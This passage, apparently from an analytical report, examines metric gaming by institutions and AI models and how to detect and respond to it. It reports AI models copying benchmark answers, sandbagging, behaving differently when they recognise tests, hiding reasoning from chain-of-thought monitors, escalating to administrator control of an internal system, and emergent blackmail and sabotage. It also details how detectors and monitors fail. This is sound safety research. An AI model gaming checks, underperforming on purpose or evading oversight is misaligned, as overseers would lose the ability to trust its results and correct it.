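Cursor also had an AI model review records of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 Max under ordinary conditions. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known fix. Those attempts account for about 55 points of Opus's 87.1% score, but sealing off the answers lowered the score by only 14.1 points. If the restrictions had no other effect, Opus could have solved about three quarters of those tasks without copying. The share of copied answers therefore greatly overstates how much copying inflated the score.

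Restricting the internet could also have made honest work harder, for example by hiding useful documentation. This effect was probably not large, since the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The size of each drop in score depends on the instructions, and Jain reports that the model tried to copy fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping.

A separate audit by the company Datacurve found that about 25% of Opus 4.6's successes in its sample came from a similar loophole, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Both findings can be true if Opus 4.6 could also have solved most of those tasks without the loophole, though the two companies may have set up their tests differently.

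Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own benchmark, based on private code, as an alternative. But its own model's score fell the most on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the audit more credible. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so even the sealed scores are only a rough guide to ability.

### When the second measurement leaks

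Leaked answers can make a second measurement falsely reassuring. Suppose an agent passes 90% of visible tests and 40% of held-out ones, a gap of 50 points. If it obtains the held-out answers, it might pass 85% of those tests, and the gap would shrink to 5 points even though its work hadn't improved.

This has already happened on a small scale. Jain describes one agent that found a website with a benchmark's hidden tests and official solution. Rogero reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark it was taking and tried to recover the answers, succeeding in two of the 18 attempts Anthropic documented.

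Blocking a model's internet access doesn't remove answers it learned in training. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) found that AI coding agents' scores on a security benchmark were inflated partly because the agents remembered published fixes. A second test therefore works best if it was written after the model's training ended and has been kept private. Each use risks leaking the test, so developers need a supply of new ones.

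### Conduct that changes under observation

Even a secret test can mislead if the actor recognises it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests in the laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a standard sequence of speeds. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Road driving differs from the laboratory test, so some difference in emissions was to be expected, but the BMW's results suggested that road driving alone couldn't explain such a large one. Regulators investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the laboratory test and fully ran the pollution controls only during it.

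People in an area can also act differently on the days when someone is measuring. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to decide whether an area's air is clean enough, and many of them sample only one day in six, on dates published in advance. An area that fails may face stricter limits on factories and lose federal money for roads.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite estimates of fine particles in the air from 2001 to 2013 to compare days when ground monitors were running with days when they were not. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, but there was almost no gap when its air had been good.

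The six-day schedule makes this strong evidence, because traffic and factory work follow a seven-day week and the monitored day falls on each day of the week in turn. Zou also found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when an intermittent monitor closed. Local governments were 10% more likely to ask residents to reduce pollution on monitored days, which suggests that some officials helped produce the gap. But the satellite data can't show who reduced their emissions, and they come from a single pass at about 10:30 each morning.

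The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later repeated the comparison with data from 2014 to 2020. It found pollution 9% higher on unmonitored days at sites that sampled one day in three. The result was inconclusive for sites that sampled one day in six, the kind Zou had mainly studied. The pollution estimates came from a model that used readings from the ground monitors as well as satellites, so they weren't a fully independent check.

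The inspectors also found pollution about 4% higher when monitors meant to run every day were off. The equipment might fail more often in dirty air, or someone might switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 monitors shut down more often on days when local governments had forecast high pollution. They found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

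The EPA Office of Inspector General said its results did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site. It recommended restricting access to the monitoring schedule and regularly comparing monitor readings with other pollution data, and the EPA agreed to both. Monitoring on random days would make it even harder to time emissions to avoid detection.

### AI models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading language models can often tell when they are being tested, and provides a way to measure how easily they recognise a particular benchmark. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also said that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before, according to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*.

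Recognising a test does no harm unless it changes the model's behaviour, and there is experimental evidence that it can. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The model they studied behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning.

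Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the tasks it believes are real and never breaks it when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, its developer will measure a rate of 0.5%. Running more tests will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be ten times too low. To correct it, the developer would need to know how often the model recognised a test, or separately measure how the model behaves in ordinary use.

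What a model says about being tested is an unreliable guide to whether it thinks it is being tested. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo warned that a fall in stated awareness could mean either that the model is less aware or that evaluators can see less of its awareness. A Forkast article quotes this warning and concludes that Sol keeps its awareness hidden, on the grounds that it reasons about grading criteria more often than its predecessor. That evidence fits the conclusion but doesn't establish it, since a model can think about how it will be graded without believing that the task is a test.

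Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's ability. It matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score may lead to fewer restrictions. A sandbagging model would do better on a second measurement that it had no reason to fail, which reverses the usual gap. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a note that said high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. The researchers had supplied the motive, so the experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but not how often one would do so unprompted.

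OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could sandbag without monitors noticing. OpenAI stressed that such findings came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, which should be closer to real use than an ordinary benchmark, monitors flagged Astra for serious misconduct about half as often as they flagged its predecessor. But OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so flags may have fallen partly because the monitors missed more misconduct.

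These problems make bad results more informative than good ones. A model that solves a dangerous task without cheating has shown that it can, while one that fails may lack the ability or may be hiding it. If a model breaks a rule even when it detects that it is being tested, that is a strong warning about its behavior in use, but following the rule under the same conditions is only weak evidence that it will keep doing so.

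## Detecting gaming by examining the work itself

A gap between two scores can show that an actor gamed some of its results, but often not which ones. To find out, a person or a separate AI model has to examine the individual cases, such as a factory's emissions or an agent's code. People and models both make mistakes, and a person may also have a reason to ignore gaming.

### Who pays the auditor

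In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. Under a scheme that a court created in 1996, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

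In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year |
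| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, who repeated a random 20% on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for more accurate auditors, in the second year only |

Late in the second year, the engineers also visited plants under the usual system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. The repeat measurements showed that the auditors were making up readings. The bunching alone could not have shown this, because plants could have been cutting pollution just enough to comply.

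Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system lowered this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the usual system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

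The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect.

Auditors are also judged by a measure. They are supposed to produce true readings, but under the usual system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, they got more work by keeping clients happy, and reporting readings just below the limit kept clients happy. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants that didn't choose or pay them. Changing how auditors were hired would therefore probably have achieved more than replacing dishonest ones. A similar conflict of interest arises when a company pays outsiders to test its AI model, or when a developer's own staff decide whether its model cheated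 on a benchmark.

### What an AI judge reads

AI agents produce far more work than people can read, so developers often use a language model to judge it. The model's chance of detecting gaming depends on what it is given. The finished code can reveal a list of stored answers, but usually not that the agent copied a fix from a website. A record of the agent's actions shows which files it opened and changed, and its chain of thought may show why.

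The judge's instructions also matter. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues gave the judge the problem, the final program and examples of gaming, such as reading the test file or storing outputs for known inputs. They asked for a verdict with supporting evidence. Other researchers ask the judge for the probability that the agent gamed the task and flag every run above a threshold.

### Comparing a judge with two simpler methods

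Gabor and colleagues gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming puzzles, in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. They looked for gaming using held-out tests, software that detected changes to the test files, and AI judges. A person reviewed the cases that any method flagged.

Nine of the puzzles had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem. On the other 145, the methods performed as follows:

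- **Held-out tests.** Nine programs passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Two had stored answers, three used rough shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests also missed three cases of gaming. In two of these, the stored answers covered so few cases that the program failed even the visible tests.
- **Edit detection.** This flagged only Google's Gemini. Five times, Gemini deleted the test script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. Once it changed the script, although its program also passed the original version. Gabor and colleagues count the change as gaming, but the program had earned its score.
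- **The judge.** GPT-5 read the 290 programs from the other two agents. It raised one false alarm and missed no known case.

The word "known" matters because people checked only some of the unflagged programs. If every method missed a program's trick, the researchers probably counted that program as honest. The judges' test included only 12 gamed programs, even counting the nine faulty puzzles, and 12 is too few to rank the best judges.

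On the faulty puzzles, the right verdict was often unclear. Two programs computed the correct answer, then used a stored list to print it with the number of decimal places each test expected. GPT-5 classified this as gaming, but the human reviewers disagreed. GPT-5 also missed two programs that gave a wrong answer to match a faulty test. It wasn't given the tests, so these answers may have looked like ordinary mistakes.

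The definition of gaming can affect the measured rate more than the judge's errors do. Some programs solved small cases properly but returned a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. With GPT-5 as the judge, 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs were classed as gaming if such shortcuts didn't count, and 25.3% if they did. A published rate of gaming therefore means little without the judge's instructions.

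### How accuracy varies with the source

Short puzzles are probably among the easiest work to judge. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put eleven public datasets of gamed and honest work into a common format. They then tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. Four of the six contain mostly short tasks. The other two, MALT and TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools.

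| Detector | Accuracy on the four other sources | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Honest work wrongly flagged, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | 35.3% |

The researchers could not test the sixth detector, Grok 4.1 Fast, on MALT because it had been withdrawn from the market. The four strongest detectors in the table were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the long records, mainly because the share of gaming they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Length may not be the cause, since the sources also differ in their tasks, their kinds of gaming and how people labelled them. But the long records most resemble what a company would need to monitor, so the lower figures are the better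 guide to how well these detectors would work in practice. Most of them are cheap models, and a stronger one might do better.

Quan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect gaming. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random gamed example as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The trained model scored 0.997 on new examples from sources it had trained on. When they left out one source at a time and tested on that source, the average was 0.895, up from 0.859 before training. On one source, training lowered the score from 0.869 to 0.729.

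A detector can become nearly perfect at detecting familiar gaming even as it gets worse at recognising gaming from other sources. Judges that rely on written instructions may have a similar weakness, because whoever writes the instructions can list only the tricks they have thought of.

### Whether to trust the agent's reasoning

The same researchers tested how much the agent's reasoning helps a judge. The table gives the AUROC for three judges, the first two on the same 800 examples and the third on nearly 5,000.

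| What the judge read | Qwen Flash | GPT-5 Nano | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 0.977 | 0.816 | 0.779 |
| Everything except the reasoning | 0.950 | 0.816 | 0.849 |
| Only the reasoning | 0.645 | 0.588 | 0.655 |

Seeing the reasoning helped the strongest judge a little and made the smallest one worse. No judge did well with the reasoning alone, so most of the useful evidence was in the rest of the record. The monitors that Baker and colleagues tested did better with the chain of thought, so the benefit probably depends on the judge.

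Reasoning text may also give a misleading account of why an agent acted. When Gemini changed the test script in EvilGenie, it wrote that it was fixing a problem with how the script handled input and output, but the change also removed the time limit on the tests. The stated reason may have been sincere, but a judge that read only the reasoning would have missed the removal. In a clearer case from RH-Detect, an agent playing a word-guessing game read the answer from a file and then invented plausible guesses, so anyone who saw only the guesses would have thought it was playing well.

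An innocent explanation should count for little until someone has checked it against the record of actions. An admission of gaming is more informative, though developers can lose this evidence if they use a monitor's verdicts in training.

### Changing the form but not the content

Another way to detect gaming is to change something about the work that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's formatting, check that the meaning is still the same, and score it again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) call this the Evaluator Stress Test in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. If an answer scores 8 with headings and bold type but 5 as plain text with the same content, three of its points came from presentation. For an agent in a simulated world, one might instead remove a bug in the physics and see whether the agent still does well.

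On 1,200 human-labelled examples from language models, 74.2% of the cases the test flagged were gamed (its precision), and it caught 78.6% of all gamed cases (its recall). On 2,156 episodes from agents trained by reinforcement learning, precision was 78.4% and recall was 81.7%.

The reinforcement-learning figures warrant caution. An earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same precision and recall for the same number of episodes but attributes them to a different method, a set of six detectors that look for signs such as sudden jumps in reward. The language-model figures don't have this problem.

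The test also needs someone to decide which changes shouldn't matter. Clear headings, for example, can make an answer more useful, so a reader who prefers the version with headings isn't necessarily being fooled.

### Looking inside the model

A detector can also read activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Researchers collect activations for examples they know to be gamed or honest, and train a small classifier to distinguish them. The classifier can then assess new examples, even those whose text looks innocent.

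Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, apply this to the reward model, which assigns the score. They train a classifier on the reward model's activations just before it produces a score. At the same time, they train a second model to get high scores while avoiding detection by the classifier, which gives the classifier new examples of gaming to learn from.

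*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, presents a method for cases where the original reward model is unavailable. It compares a language model's answers before and after training and builds a new reward model that explains the difference. It then breaks the new model's activations into simpler features and looks for those that contribute unusually heavily to the scores of known gamed answers. This method detected gaming with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for a threshold on the score alone.

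That result is promising, but it doesn't show whether activations detect gaming better than a judge that reads the text. The best judge in RH-Detect had an AUROC of 0.96, but on different data. The method also needs known examples of each kind of gaming, so it too may miss unfamiliar kinds.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if gaming is rare. If 200 of 10,000 runs involve gaming, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800 will raise 180 correct flags and 294 false ones, so only 38% of its flags will be right. The two best detectors in RH-Detect had similar error rates, assuming about half of the examples there were gamed.

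The result depends heavily on how common gaming is:

| Runs that involve gaming | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18 | 299 | 6% |
| 2% | 180 | 294 | 38% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 240 | 88% |

According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found gaming in 18 of 789 runs when it evaluated GPT-5, and its judge missed 16.7% of the gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest ones. At those rates, the judge would have raised about 50 flags, of which 15 would have been correct.

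For the same reason, precision measured on a test set may not hold in ordinary use. If half of the 1,200 examples in the Evaluator Stress Test were gamed, its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 27% of the honest ones. If only 2% of runs were gamed, fewer than 6% of its flags would be right at the same error rates.

The number of flags is also a poor estimate of how much gaming there is. In the first example, the monitor flagged 4.7% of runs when the true rate was 2%. Someone who knows the monitor's error rates can correct for this:

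true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

This gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 2%. But if the false-flag rate is 4% rather than 3%, the same number of flags implies a true rate of 0.9%. Rare gaming is therefore hard to measure unless people have checked how often the monitor flags honest runs, using many such runs.

A second review makes the flags much more reliable. Suppose a person reads all 474 flagged runs and confirms 90% of the gamed ones and, wrongly, 10% of the honest ones. They confirm 191 runs, 85% of them gamed. The two stages together miss 38 of the 200 gamed runs, compared with 20 for the monitor alone.

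But the second reviewer may suspect the same honest runs as the first. If the second reviewer wrongly confirms half of those runs, only 52% of the confirmed cases are actually gaming. A second model from the same family, reading the same record, is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. It helps to give the second reviewer more evidence, for example by sharing the tests or letting them run the program.

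Reviewing flagged runs can't reveal gaming that the monitor missed, so someone also has to read a random sample of the unflagged runs, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a random sample of readings. In the first example, a sample of 500 unflagged runs would contain about one missed case on average. If the monitor were missing half of all gaming, the sample would contain about five, enough to suggest a problem.

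An easier way to check the monitor is to plant gamed runs among the real ones and count how many it finds. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the employer randomly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. Planted runs measure the catch rate directly, but only for tricks that someone already knows how to plant.

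## Responding to gaming once it is found

A rule-maker who has confirmed that an actor gamed a measure has four main options. Repairing the measure is usually the easiest, since it may take only a better test or a tighter definition, but the actor may find another gap. Penalising the gaming requires continuous monitoring and may teach the actor to evade detection. With an AI system, the developer can also change what the system learns from gaming by retraining it with a method that researchers only partly understand. The last option is to tolerate some gaming or withdraw the measure, which gives up some or all of its benefits.

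### Repairing the measure

A repair can stop a known exploit, as Thaman's hardened test environments did and as the revised chip limits did for Nvidia's A800, but the actor may then look for another. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening while the Qwen team trained a coding model on real bugs from GitHub. Programmers had already fixed these bugs, so the team removed the links and saved branches through which an agent could read the fix. Later in training, agents tried to reconnect their copy of the project to GitHub or download the project again.

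The developers kept network access because an honest agent needs it to read documentation and install software. They blocked any command that contained both a link to a project and the name of a download tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. Based on reading the agents' records, they report that this effectively eliminated the gaming. An agent could still, in principle, get around the rule by saving the link in a file with one command and downloading from it with another.

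*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later paper from the Qwen team, says that cleaning up the environment isn't enough. Agents using another Qwen model retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts at the training tasks. Of those attempts, 72% passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Only 41% of attempts that tampered with the evaluation software passed. The repairs had apparently kept tampering, but not copying, from helping agents pass, although agents may also have tampered mainly when they were stuck.

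Fixing a flaw also doesn't undo what the system has already learned. Rogero describes how OpenAI models exploited an internal company system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face. We can't tell from one case whether an earlier copy of the models would have behaved better, but a developer who has rewarded gaming for weeks should consider going back to a copy saved before it began, as well as fixing the flaw.

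*The Verification Horizon* argues that no single grader can solve the problem, because a good one needs three qualities that rarely occur together. It must be practical to use throughout training, cover most of what the user wants, and be hard to fool. Automatic tests are practical and fairly hard to fool but cover little. A language model acting as judge is practical and covers more, but a system in training can learn to fool it. Human experts cover a lot and are hard to fool, but they can't read enough of the work.

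The Qwen team trained models to build web pages, using a judge that looked at the code and at pictures of the page. The judge rewarded longer code, so the models wrote more and more of it. The team then had software click buttons and fill in forms on the page, and showed the judge recordings of what happened. Training this way produced better pages without the growth in code length.

Sometimes the task needs fixing as well as the grader. The Qwen team found tasks whose instructions referred to private discussions, and tests that could be passed only by reproducing a typo from the original program. An honest agent is unlikely to pass such a test, so training can reinforce only lucky guesses and shortcuts. When the team removed the tasks that an AI reviewer judged faulty, the trained model did better on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third.

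A developer can also edit a reward model directly. Many reward models end by multiplying each internal feature of an answer by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose correctness has a weight of 2 and sounding certain has a weight of 1. A correct answer with proper caveats has 1 unit of correctness and none of certainty, so it scores 2. A worse answer with 0.6 units of correctness and 1 of certainty scores 2.2. If the developer sets the weight on certainty to zero, the correct answer still scores 2 and the worse one drops to 1.2.

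In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) do something similar. They collect pairs of answers in which a reward model scored the gamed one higher, find the combination of features that separates the two, and subtract it from the weights. Across eight reward models, the preference for genuine answers rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of gaming they targeted. On other kinds, it fell slightly in three of the eight models. These figures come from fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show how well the edit would hold up in training, when a language model could learn to exploit the reward model's remaining flaws.

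### Penalising what a monitor catches

The Qwen team added a monitor to training to deal with copying. The monitor compares each agent's commands, files and network use with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the page that contains the original fix. Training penalises attempts that match. After each stage, an AI reviewer reads a sample of attempts and adds new tricks to the list. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

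| Result of the attempt | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed but flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have preferred the model that gamed more. But the 20-point rise in unflagged passes probably overstates the improvement in honest work. The first model might have solved some of the flagged tasks without looking anything up, as Opus 4.8 apparently could when Cursor sealed off the answers. The figures also come from the same monitor that shaped the training, so any trick it missed would count as honest work. Repeating the tests with the answers sealed off would be a better check.

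A monitor that also reads the chain of thought catches more gaming, but penalising what it finds there is risky. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) describes coding experiments in which models could respond by obscuring their reasoning and continuing to game the tests.

A variation on the earlier two-strategy model shows that this can happen without any plan to deceive. Suppose a system plans a shortcut openly in 10% of attempts, takes it without mentioning it in 0.1%, and works honestly in the rest. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.5. A shortcut earns 1, or 0 if the monitor catches it, and the monitor catches 95% of open shortcuts and 5% of silent ones. Each update multiplies each strategy's share by e raised to the power of its average reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

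| Updates | Attempts that game the test | Attempts that the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 90% | 4.5% |

After ten updates, the number of flags has fallen by 94%, but gaming is almost as common as before. After twenty, gaming is nine times as common as at the start and the monitor flags it half as often.

Penalising actions can fail in the same way, but an agent's actions are usually harder to disguise than its reasoning. An agent that copies a fix has to get it from somewhere, and its command log may show where. However, it can often copy the fix without giving its reason in its chain of thought. It therefore makes sense to penalise actions and use the reasoning only for detection. OpenAI said in 2026 that it still aims to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

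Developers have found this policy hard to keep. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought (CoT) of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic made a similar mistake, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time.

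These accidents are consistent with the earlier experiment, because a grader that happens to see the reasoning probably puts much less pressure on it than a monitor that penalises every admission of gaming. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also found that reinforcement learning at its current scale doesn't seem to make reasoning meaningfully less useful to monitors.

A developer can also reward honesty about gaming. Siegel and Turpin, writing for the AI company Scale, describe models that learned to choose a wrong answer when a hint in the question showed that it would be rewarded. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A. Ordinary models usually invented a justification for A. Models that had first been trained to say when a hint influenced them still learned to exploit the hints, but almost always admitted it. Such admissions make gaming easier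 to detect later, provided that nobody penalises the models for making them.

### When gaming leads to other misconduct

If learning to game changes how a model behaves elsewhere, fixing the exploit isn't enough. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a change in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Their experiment went roughly as follows:

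1. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with tests that a program could pass without solving the problem. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, say that the instructions included hints about the exploits.
2. The models learned to game the tests. They also began to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although the coding tests didn't reward any of this.
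3. The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like requests. This removed the misconduct from chat-like tests. But in tests where the models acted as agents, up to 70% of it remained, according to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*.
4. In other runs, they told the models during training that gaming the tests was acceptable. The models still gamed them, but misconduct elsewhere was 75% to 90% lower.

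Researchers call the spread of misconduct emergent misalignment, and they call the instruction in the last step inoculation prompting. Anthropic said it had started using inoculation prompting to train Claude.

The proposed explanation is that models learn from their original training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. Rewarding a model for cheating against instructions therefore also strengthens a general rule-breaking character. If the instructions allow the exploit, an obedient model could use it too, so rewarding it should strengthen that character less.

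A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an assistant is a rule-breaker. A rule-breaker exploits a test 90% of the time, whatever the instructions are. An obedient assistant does so 1% of the time if the instructions forbid it and 80% of the time if they allow it. Seeing the assistant use a forbidden exploit multiplies the odds that it is a rule-breaker by 90, which raises the chance from 1% to 48%. Seeing it use an allowed exploit multiplies the odds by only 1.125, so the chance stays near 1%. Training doesn't perform this calculation, but it may change the model in a similar way.

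One objection is that the researchers built the setting to produce the effect, by choosing tasks with exploitable tests and giving the models hints. The experiment therefore can't show how often ordinary training would lead to the same result. The setup less clearly explains the later sabotage, since the hints were about passing tests. Comparing models that received the same hints but differed in whether they learned to game could test this.

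Jose and Stastny's smaller experiment allows such a comparison. They trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 ImpossibleBench programming puzzles with false tests, and mentioned the possible exploits in its instructions. They then tested the model in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a new monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules so that the company would expand the model's role.

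Other misconduct rose at about the time the model learned to game the tests, and didn't rise in runs where it never learned to, so the hints alone don't explain the rise. When the instructions added that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still gamed the tests, but its other misconduct stayed close to the level seen in models that had never gamed them.

This is good independent support, though it comes from one model and one set of tasks. Jose and Stastny also cite an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in which inoculation had no measurable benefit for the models tested. How well the method works may depend on the model, the tasks or the wording of the instruction.

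Jose and Stastny also tried to deliver the message in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to game the tests, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to game without the documents. A model's stated view of gaming is therefore a poor predictor of how learning to game will affect it.

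### Misconduct that returns with a cue

Inoculation can also leave misconduct that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to give personal answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format used for those answers. When the training prompts included an inoculation instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler in tests without the instruction, but did so nearly every time in tests that repeated it. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in many cases.

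That experiment trained the model on fixed examples that it hadn't written. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own attempts, which today usually include reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested each of these differences separately by training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the test repeated the inoculation instruction.

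| Model and training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1, its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answers written with reasoning that the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, the same answers with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Both differences seem to help, which may partly explain why inoculation worked well at Anthropic. The last two rows give the fairest comparison for reasoning because their answers are the same. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, and their target behaviour was lying rather than gaming a test, so the rates may not apply to models that learn to game tests through reinforcement learning.

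Adding good examples to the training data can hide misconduct in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers like code. After any of these remedies, a developer should therefore also test the model on tasks like those where the gaming occurred. After inoculation, the developer should also test it with the inoculation instruction and with the opposite instruction. These tests may still miss misconduct that is triggered by a cue the developer didn't think of.

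The permission given in inoculation can also make a model learn to game sooner, so it gets less practice at honest work. A developer who knows how to fix the tests should do that first and keep inoculation for exploits that may remain. A health ministry can't easily copy the method, because managers who had permission to game a target would still have a reason to game it after the ministry withdrew permission.

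### Tolerating gaming or withdrawing the measure

A measure can be worth keeping even if people continue to game it. The right comparison is with what would happen without it, since a perfect version may not be available. The four-hour hospital target led to placeholder admissions, but it probably also saved lives. On that evidence, dropping it to stop those admissions would have been a mistake.

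Preventing gaming can cost more than it saves. Suppose a ministry sets a target that produces benefits worth £10 million a year, gaming does £3 million of harm, and audits that would halve the gaming cost £2 million. The audits would prevent only £1.5 million of harm, so the ministry should tolerate the gaming. If the harm grew to £6 million, the audits would prevent £3 million and be worth paying for. The ministry should withdraw the target only if the harm and the cost of controlling it together exceed £10 million, or if a different measure would do better.

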